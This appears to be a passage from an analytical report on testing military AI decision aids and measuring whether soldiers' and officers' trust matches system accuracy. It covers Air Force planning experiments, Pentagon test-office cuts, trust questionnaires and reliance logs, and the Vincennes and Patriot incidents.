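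Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI-generated plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and Breaking Defense points out that such errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. In one case, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. The organisers said that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. That prediction needs to be tested on new problems, because an adjustment chosen after seeing the answers may not work as well elsewhere.

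Large numbers of options also create work for the staff who have to check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, about 90 options for each problem would be invalid. At a minute per option, a staff officer would need five hours to check all the options for one problem.

The best-known figures come from the third experiment, in September, with American, Canadian and British operators. Tools from seven teams drafted courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft to new bases or protecting a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48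 per cent of their plans met the same description.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the scorers, gives their criteria or says whether they knew which plans came from machines. An officer who knows a plan came from a new tool might mark it generously or look harder for mistakes.

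The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. The operators had an hour, about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 per cent result had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could process them. In a real operation, someone would have to do that work under the same time pressure, and the 19 minutes might then seem less slow. Weather, which the tools had handled badly in July, was included only when people added its effects by hand.

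The accounts also do not give the number of plans behind the percentages, which strongly affects how precise those percentages are. If the best tool produced 100 plans and 97 were valid, the 95 per cent confidence range for its true rate is about 91 to 99 per cent. If it produced 33 and 32 were valid, the range is 84 to almost 100 per cent. Picking the best of seven tools also tends to overstate the winner's true rate. If all seven had a true rate of 90 per cent and each produced 33 plans, at least one would by luck score 97 per cent or better about two times in three.

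Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, unless the numbers were tiny. The experiment is fair evidence that well-prepared software can produce workable options faster than people who are short of time and working outside their specialism, as is common in war. It is much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on familiar problems. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If the other 12 take three hours, an instant draft would shorten the whole process by less than twenty minutes.

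Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If staffs use the output as a starting point, the most useful measures are how long they take to produce a checked and corrected plan and how good that plan is. The Air Force has continued the series with another two-week experiment, reported in September 2026 (Henley, 2026).

### Why plans are harder to score

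Testers cannot check a plan against a known correct answer, as they can with a vehicle label, and the staff will carry out at most one of the plans they compare. "Viable" is also a low standard, because it suggests that a force could carry out the plan, but not that the plan is better than the alternatives.

One method is to have experts rate the system's answers. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated answers from three language models to five questions about air combat, from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). On the advantage of flying as a section instead of alone, two models averaged 4.67 and the other 4.00. An average of 4.67 means that two pilots gave a five and one a four, while the reported spread around 4.00 implies a five, a four and a three. The totals differ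 by only two points, so one pilot could have erased the difference by rating differently. The questions also had answers in a published manual on fighter tactics, and experts would probably disagree more about how to cross a river under fire.

Simulation is another option. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes running rival plans through an AI-based war game and comparing their probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. This allows thousands of runs and produces numbers that look exact, but the results depend on the game's assumptions. If the simulated enemy moves its reserve slowly, every plan that needs a slow reserve will score well. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) also uses simulation to compare options, and lists how to evaluate the simulated results among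 its open research questions.

Testers can make plans easier to evaluate by splitting the work in two. Software can first fail any plan that breaks the limits on fuel, range, timing or bridge loads. Experts can then judge the remaining plans without knowing who wrote them. These should include plans written by staff without AI, and all should use the same format, because the writing style may otherwise reveal which ones the machine wrote. Testers should also report how often the experts agreed, because an average score means little if two experienced officers rank the same plans in opposite orders.

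In simulations, testers can repeat the comparison with different assumptions about the enemy. A plan that ranks first only when the enemy is slow should be rated lower than one that ranks second every time. These methods don't provide a true success rate, but they can show that a tool regularly produces impossible or fragile plans, which is enough to reject it.

### When old results expire

Test results describe one version of a system under particular conditions. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires programme managers to set criteria for new tests after fielding, and test strategies must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment. Under the instruction, testers should also review data already accepted, in case later changes to hardware or software have affected it.

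A new model version is the clearest example of a change that makes some test evidence out of date. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, evidence about how often Claude misread an intelligence report stopped applying, although evidence about the map or the radio link may still have applied. According to the manual, even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because training involves chance. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer can change its performance too.

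Testers can test every new version on a fixed set of old problems within hours, then run a shorter trial with soldiers if the results differ. They need to add new problems from time to time, as the manual also requires. Otherwise developers will gradually learn what is in the set, and the problems will stop resembling the war.

A classifier's alerts can become less reliable in a new theatre even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose the division moves to a region where two vehicles in 1,000 are launchers instead of 20. With the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the classifier now gives about two true alerts and 50 false ones per 1,000 vehicles. Fewer than 4 per cent of its alerts are right, down from 27 per cent. The region may also have different trees, different lorries and more civilian traffic, all of which could change the detection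 and false-alarm rates.

Changes in enemy tactics are the hardest to notice, because nobody announces them. The system's success may even cause them. For example, an enemy that has lost enough launchers under trees will try hiding them in barns. The only protection is to keep checking the system's output against what is actually on the ground.

Suppose the force accepted an error rate of 10 per cent. The staff take 50 recent cases at random, find out what was really there, and discover ten errors where they expected about five. If the true rate is still 10 per cent, the chance of ten or more errors is:

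P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − P(X ≤ 9) ≈ 0.025

If a system's error rate is still 10 per cent, a sample of 50 cases will show ten or more errors by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time. Staff who see that many errors therefore have good reason to retest, but they don't yet have proof that the system is worse. A unit that made this check every month would order at least one needless retest in about one year in four, even if the error rate never changed. The check can also miss a real increase in errors. If the rate had doubled to 20 per cent, 50 cases would show ten or more errors only about 56 per cent of the time. A larger sample would do better, but someone has to check what was true in each case, including the cases where the system raised no alert.

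During a retest, a unit can stop using the affected function or go back to the previous version. The manual tells testers to support both options. Going back helps if the new version caused the errors, but not if the enemy did.

### The test office and the push for speed

The military services run most of these tests themselves. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors the tests of selected programmes and reports independently on them to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

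In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. His memo called some of its functions redundant and "non-essential", and capped its staff at 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year.

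GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026, but the land warfare group had only five, down from 19 before the cuts. Remaining staff said that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

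The office also lost contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that held its test data. Staff told GAO that they had no access to the central data for roughly two months. These details appear in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Both are Democrats who criticize the cuts, but they take most of their figures from GAO. They also complain that the test office's annual public reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, and Terrill (2026) confirms in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office took all of them down. The department may still have the results, but outsiders can no longer check on the website whether a system passed.

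The pressure to field AI quickly has grown. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" the department wants to remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. *DoD Manual 5000.101* is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it while it remains in force, and a programme manager who checks only whether it is in force may be misled.

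The president's memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to assure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also directs them to prevent companies from modifying a system that troops depend on without prior approval. That should help testers, since an unannounced update can make their results obsolete. The fact sheet doesn't specify how much testing counts as assurance. Congress's defence act for 2026 provides for an AI model assessment and oversight framework, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its duties.

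Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that delay is itself dangerous. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument has some merit. If unaided analysts find 60 per cent of launchers and a classifier would raise that to 80, a division that faces 100 launchers a month misses 20 more each month it waits. Early use also reveals faults that testers did not think of, and a model that spends a year in testing may be out of date when it arrives.

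But the argument assumes that the classifier raises the figure to 80. If jamming or decoys lower it to 50, the division misses ten more launchers each month than it would without the classifier, and the loss may go unnoticed. Suppliers and programme offices want the system to succeed, so they have little incentive to look for that result. An independent tester can withhold the test data, choose difficult conditions and report a failure without damaging their own programme. But a tester without expertise in electronic warfare may not know which conditions are difficult.

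How quickly a force should field a system depends largely on how soon its users would notice an error and how much harm the error could do before then. A tool that summarises supply records can go to a few units early, because a clerk can check its totals against the records and correct them. A tool that recommends strikes needs more evidence before it is fielded, because its users cannot see on the screen which targets it has missed, and a strike cannot be undone.

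Fast-track programmes make operational testing harder to enforce. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a route for prototyping and fielding systems quickly, and GAO reported concerns that the services might be using it to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the test office's oversight list, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

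Much of the delay comes from leaving testing until the end. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in short, repeated rounds and keep collecting users' views. If testers had joined that early, they could have asked for winter film before the developers trained the first version of the classifier. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of the recommendations by August 2026.

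## Measuring whether users' trust matches the system

A system can pass every test and still do harm, or be useless, because of how people use it. Suppose two drone crews receive the same classifier. One crew forwards nearly every label without looking at the footage. The other had a run of false alarms in its first week and now ignores most alerts. The classifier is equally accurate for both crews, so its test scores reveal neither problem. Evaluators can look for these problems by asking the crews how much they trust the system or by recording what they do with its output, though the two methods can give different results.

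### Asking users

Psychologists have written many questionnaires to measure trust in technology. McGrath (2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for aspects of it. One with military origins is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that no longer supports the Pentagon's test office. Users rate nine statements, which produces a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more trust. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations." The other five concern performance, and include "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds."

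Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated the TOAST questionnaire on military-affiliated and civilian samples. The answers fell into the two expected groups, understanding and performance, and each group predicted people's scores on related concepts. This is evidence that the questionnaire measures something coherent, but it doesn't show whether people act on their answers.

An older and very popular scale, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has weaker foundations. One of its twelve statements, "The system is deceptive", is a poor fit for a vehicle classifier. Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticize its developers for not reporting how they turned a list of words into statements, and for using non-standard statistical analysis. Rewording a scale to suit a particular system is also risky. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025)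 warns that changes to a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

A questionnaire is cheap, and evaluators can use it before anyone has used the system. But people may not know how well they understand a system. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) gave the TOAST questionnaire to 294 paid online participants who had not yet used the software. Half of them had read a text that didn't explain how it worked. The average score for understanding was still about 5.6 out of 7.

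The participants then sorted pictures of live cartridges from pictures of empty casings. A program called Helper indicated where it would send each item. The participant could accept this, or press a key and sort the item by hand after a one-second delay. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. In a later stage, participants chose between Helper and manual sorting for four items at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

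Trust scores moved slightly in the right direction. After the first stage, the average had fallen from 5.59 to 5.20 among people with the poor version of Helper and had hardly changed among people with the good one. The poor version was wrong four times in ten but still scored above the middle of the scale. In the second stage, people could no longer overrule Helper one item at a time. Scores then fell to 4.96 for the poor version and 5.27 for the good one, although Helper was no less accurate than before. Trust scores therefore seem to depend partly on the conditions under which people have to use a system.

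Porter and Fealing also checked whether TOAST scores predicted behaviour. As the penalty rose, more people sorted by hand, from 56 per cent at the lowest penalty to 66–69 per cent at the highest ones. But participants' final TOAST scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how steeply their choices changed as the penalty rose.

This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks. Someone who always uses Helper and someone who never does both have a slope of zero, so the comparison can't show whether people with high trust scores rely on Helper more overall. Commanders would want to know which users become more careful when more is at stake, and the comparison does suggest that trust scores won't identify them. However, the participants weren't soldiers, and the most they could lose in the penalty stage was a 50-cent bonus.

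### Recording what users do

Evaluators can instead log each recommendation, what the user did with it and, later, whether the recommendation was right. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends building data recording into military systems from the start, so that evaluators can also learn from exercises and real missions.

Suppose two units each receive 200 recommendations from the same system, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong.

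| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A follows | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Unit A rejects | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unit B follows | 138 | 2 | 140 |
| Unit B rejects | 22 | 38 | 60 |

Both units follow 70 per cent of the recommendations, so a log of how often they accept the system's advice would show no difference. The errors are in two of the four cells for each unit. The over-trust rate is a share of the wrong recommendations, and the under-trust rate is a share of the right ones:

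Over-trust rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

Unit A: 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

Unit B: 2 ÷ 40 = 5%

Under-trust rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Unit A: 40 ÷ 160 = 25%

Unit B: 22 ÷ 160 ≈ 14%

Unit B is better on both counts. Unit A has some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since it follows 75 per cent of the right ones and only 50 per cent of the wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision, unit A decides correctly 140 times and unit B 176 times. A unit that followed every recommendation would be correct 160 times, so unit A would do better to follow them all.

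The example also shows that calibrated trust depends on which recommendations people reject, not only on how many. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, following it 80 per cent of the time is not enough. A unit that followed 160 of these recommendations at random would, on average, follow 128 right ones and 32 wrong ones, and reject 8 wrong ones. It would therefore be correct only 136 times on average, fewer than unit A.

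The over-trust rates are imprecise because each is based on only 40 cases. The 95 per cent confidence range is about 34 to 66 per cent for unit A and 1 to 17 per cent for unit B. This problem gets worse as systems improve. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, 200 recommendations would include only about ten wrong ones, and evaluators would have to plant errors to learn much about over-trust. But if they planted too many, users would notice and become more suspicious than in normal work.

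The table also omits every case where the system gave no recommendation, so it can't show errors of omission such as the unwatched treeline. Evaluators have to add a sample of those cases and check what was there.

Even a complete log doesn't show why people followed the advice. An analyst who labels a truck a launcher after the software did may have reached that conclusion independently. Evaluators can separate agreement from reliance by having the analyst record a judgement first, then showing the software's answer and counting how often the analyst changes the judgement. This slows the work and may make the analyst more careful than usual. Porter and Fealing add that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. Staff officers may also rely on it because their boss told them to. A unit that follows advice under time pressure in an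 exercise may behave differently when it has more time.

Evaluators therefore need both questionnaires and data on how often users follow the system's advice. If a unit reports high trust but rejects most of the advice, the cause may be something other than distrust, such as a slow network or a rule that requires a second signature. If a unit reports low trust but follows nearly all the advice, the staff may lack the time or authority to act on their doubts.

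### The Army's soldier studies

The Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to improve these methods. The department was then allotting about $20 million to the project, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. The university acknowledged in its announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust.

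An Army laboratory in New Jersey handled the part of the work on armed drones and robots. It collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six kinds of event (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
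| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone capabilities, handled equipment and heard failures explained | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed four-legged robot | After use |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought an opposing force with simulated munitions over three weeks | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
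| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 18 with the drone, 6 with the robot | Dropped training rounds on fixed targets; practised with the robot's weapon | Before and after training, and after use |

Because the design surveys the same soldiers before and after they use a system, it can show whether trust changes with experience. The researchers also attached recorders and body cameras to some soldiers and lived alongside a unit for a month, so they could compare what soldiers wrote with what they did. An earlier Army study, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022), examined measures of team trust alongside crews' performance in live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson in 2020.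 But both projects mostly concern weapons. In the New Jersey laboratory's programme, only the engineering event included software for planning missions, which is closer to staff work.

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because it considered existing ones too general for weapons in battle. Experienced soldiers at West Point, the Army's officer academy, helped write questions that compared the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, in tasks where a mistake could kill. The tasks included staying concealed, covering a flank and avoiding fire on friendly troops.

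The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. The analysis produced four groups. Three concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blamed confusing questions and "double-barreled" ones, which combine two questions, so a soldier who agrees with only half has no good answer. The sample was also small, with 67 soldiers in total across the three events, and repeated answers from the same soldier add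 less information than answers from new ones.

The live-fire event had the best design for studying calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups and planned for some groups' drones to perform better than others'. If the soldiers' trust was calibrated, the groups with worse drones should have come to trust them less. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users adjusted the weapon's sights and completed a round of practice.

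The researchers rightly call the breakdown "an important data point on Soldier trust", but it is hard to interpret. A soldier whose drone has just broken has good reason to trust it less, so a lower trust score afterwards would be a sign of calibration. It would be weak evidence of whether the soldier trusted the AI, since a drone with a broken airframe is useless however good its software is. The article gives no trust scores and describes the analysis as unfinished. So far the project has produced a good way of collecting data and a questionnaire that needs rewriting, but no finding on whether soldiers' trust matched the systems.

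The same laboratory also surveyed more than 130 soldiers about what they would want from autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that soldiers judged the whole weapon, including its batteries and weather resistance, not just the AI. Before using one in combat, they wanted to know how it told friend from foe and how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions. Decision-makers wanted above all to have used it themselves in varied and difficult conditions. They also wanted to hear from soldiers who had done so and see test results from disinterested third parties.

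The soldiers' answers about accuracy and confidence are hard to reconcile. In free-text replies, they wanted the weapon to identify friend and foe with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire. Asked how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its report, their answers averaged 70 to 80 per cent. If an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy, about one in four of the reports it makes at 75 per cent confidence will be wrong. The soldiers may have had less dangerous steps in mind, such as tracking a vehicle. The samples were also small, with 22 people answering one of the confidence questionnaires and ten the other. But the soldiers may also have thought a confidence score of 75 per cent was safer than it is. A commander who sets a confidence threshold for acting should tell users how many errors it allows.

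In April 2025 the centre published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an outside research log. Companion guides cover how to design human-machine teams and how to test the way people work with AI.

It is unclear whether the centre still operates. At its launch, the official responsible promised to support it through the 2024 fiscal year but only hoped for money after that. In 2025, the Army researchers were still relying on future funding to finish interpreting their data. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, March 2025) lists the laboratory's studies of controllers and crew layouts, then under way, and its plans for more events with soldiers. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open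 call to industry seeking new tools* reports that the Pentagon's AI office has also asked companies for a comprehensive way to measure users' trust, including how it may break down.

### Pilots and the ground-collision system

A three-week exercise can't show how trust develops over years. The US Air Force has a longer record with the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which it began fielding in 2014. The system uses conventional automation rather than machine learning. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the cockpit video became well known among pilots.

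The designers of the Air Force's automatic collision avoidance system ranked preventing crashes below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason, because a pilot may switch the system off if it takes control during a low attack run when there is no danger of a crash. Joseph Lyons and colleagues found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) that test pilots' trust depended partly on how well the system avoided these unwanted activations, on whether its manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated its reliability.

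Saves should raise pilots' trust in the system and unwanted activations should lower it, but pilots learn about them in different ways. Suppose that 500 pilots fly for a year, and the system makes two saves and 50 unwanted pull-ups. Very few pilots will experience a save, while up to 50 will experience an unwanted pull-up, so pilots will learn about the benefit mostly from videos and colleagues' stories. A pilot who looked only at the activations would see that 96 per cent were unwanted, but leaving the system on would still be sensible if those pull-ups were harmless and the two saves prevented two deaths. An air force can therefore support calibrated trust by publicising the numbers of both saves and unwanted pull-ups.

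An air force could measure pilots' reliance on the system by recording how often they switch it off, and whether they do so more after an unwanted activation. A count of saves doesn't measure trust, because an unconscious pilot made the decision to rely on the system earlier, by leaving it on. The air force could also check whether pilots fly lower or recover later after hearing about the saves. That would be over-trust, and it could offset some of the safety the system adds.

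### Reliance as a stand-in for trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to much of this measurement. They point out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure both in largely the same way, by counting how often people follow the AI. Such a count can't show whether people followed the AI because they trusted it.

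They also argue that calibration requires someone who can say which output was correct, a fixed standard to judge it by, and a decision whose options and aims are already settled. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because that path is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. In a two-by-two table, the hiker has followed a correct recommendation. But the important question was whether to take either path at all, rather than wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

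A staff can make the same mistake. Suppose the plan generator correctly identifies the fastest route to the river, and the staff follow its advice when they should have asked whether to cross at all that night. Their over-trust rate for route recommendations would be zero because the route they accepted was in fact the fastest.

An answer to the first part of the objection was already available. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, openly use reliance as a proxy for trust because nobody has a definitive measure of what people think of their teammates. They don't aim to discover users' mental states. Instead they measure how much a team loses by following the wrong opinions. In simplified form:

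Calibration distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward from the actual decisions

A distance of zero means that the team chose correctly every time between the human's opinion and the AI's. Unlike a simple count of errors, this measure can give some errors more weight than others. If every error counts for one point, unit A loses 60 points, unit B loses 24, and a unit that follows every recommendation loses 40. If following a wrong recommendation counts for ten points, as it might when the recommendation is a strike, the losses are 240, 42 and 400. Unit A's poorly judged caution makes it worse than the unit that follows everything when all errors count equally, but much better when following a wrong recommendation counts for more.

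If a crew follows correct labels and rejects wrong ones, its commander has little need to know how the crew feels about the classifier. The crew's opinion matters more when conditions change. A crew might reject bad labels because it knows the software fails in snow, or because a sergeant checks every label. The first crew may cope in fog, but the second may not cope without the sergeant. Evaluators can look for this difference by asking users to predict where the system will fail and then testing them there.

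The reply doesn't help with the hiker, because Henrique and Santos can calculate their distance only for past decisions, and only if they know what the best decision would have produced. Nobody knows that for a river crossing that happened once. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that judging the process instead is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success. They accept calibration only for well-defined problems.

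For the division's two programs, evaluators can use the two-by-two table to assess the classifier's labels and the plan generator's routes and fuel figures. For the rest of the plan, they could record whether officers wrote down an option of their own before seeing the software's, how many of the software's assumptions they checked, and whether anyone asked if the mission still made sense. They could also plant a false assumption in a draft plan, such as a bridge that no longer exists, and see whether anyone finds it before the order goes out.

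## Evidence on over-trust and under-trust among soldiers and officers

Much of the argument about soldiers' trust in AI rests on two accidents with older automated systems. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes supposedly trusted their computer too little, and in 2003 the crews of Patriot missile batteries trusted theirs too much. The records support the claim about the Patriot crews better than the claim about the Vincennes crew.

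### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting a surface battle in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system, Aegis.

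*The Fog of War*, the US Navy's own history from its Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a more complicated account. Aegis did pick up the airliner's civilian identification signal soon after take-off, but it also picked up a military signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airfield. An operator matched the military signal to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both kinds of signal.

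The crew also concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter, when it was actually flying slowly and climbing, according to the official inquiry described in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether someone confused the computer's track number for Flight 655 with that of another aircraft. If so, a sailor who asked for the airliner's altitude could have received an accurate altitude for the other aircraft.

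On this evidence, the crew had correct data, but they combined some of it with a signal from another aircraft and misread the rest. They didn't see a correct verdict and distrust it. They probably thought they were acting on what Aegis showed, so more trust in it might not have saved the airliner.

Patriot units in Iraq had 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two in which they shot down friendly aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory called this 18 per cent rate of friendly fire unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

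The crews were trained to trust the software with heavy missile attacks in mind. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought such attacks would require this largely automatic design, but this war brought few missiles. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Operators who doubted the software also had little to check it against. SpaceNews reports that the identification systems performed poorly and that nobody could combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors.

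The Army laboratory recommended more effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise crews needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Ten years after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. A psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s wrote in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

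Accidents show how trust can go wrong but not how often, because nobody investigates when a crew rightly ignores a bad alert. To measure that, researchers have to give people both good and bad advice and count how often they follow each.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst or, in some trials, no opinion. The researchers made the opinions right or wrong at random, and participants who received one could keep or change their first answer.

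The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures cover only the easier trials, in which participants could see every feature they needed. They also make over-trust look rarer than it was, because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. The cadets completed 2,360 trials, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, and half of all trials were easy:

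2,360 × 0.44 × 0.5 ≈ 519

Kahn and colleagues report 516 trials, which must be nearly all the easy trials with AI advice. Only about half of these (258) can have contained wrong advice. In the researchers' regression, which uses only wrong-advice trials, the estimated rate is 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent range 4 to 12) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15 to 21), so the cadets still did better.

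The figure for under-trust has a more serious problem. The paper reports "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and concludes that the two groups hardly differ. But it counts a trial as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, even if the participant's first answer already matched the AI's and there was no reason to switch. Leaving out those trials would reduce the total to about 260, because random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time.

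A rough correction is possible. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they were equally accurate in the experiment, then:

Trials with correct AI advice: about 258

Trials in which the cadet kept the first answer: 229

First answers that were already right: 0.77 × 258 ≈ 199

Wrong answers kept despite correct advice: 229 − 199 = 30, out of 258 − 199 = 59

On this estimate, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when they needed it. The same calculation gives about 80 per cent for the public, who were right in only 52 per cent of practice rounds. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice, contrary to the paper's conclusion. But the estimate for cadets is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy of their first answers. It falls to about a quarter if those answers were right 85 per cent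 of the time, and rises to more than 60 per cent if they were right 70 per cent of the time. The 44 per cent figure should not be used as a rate of under-trust.

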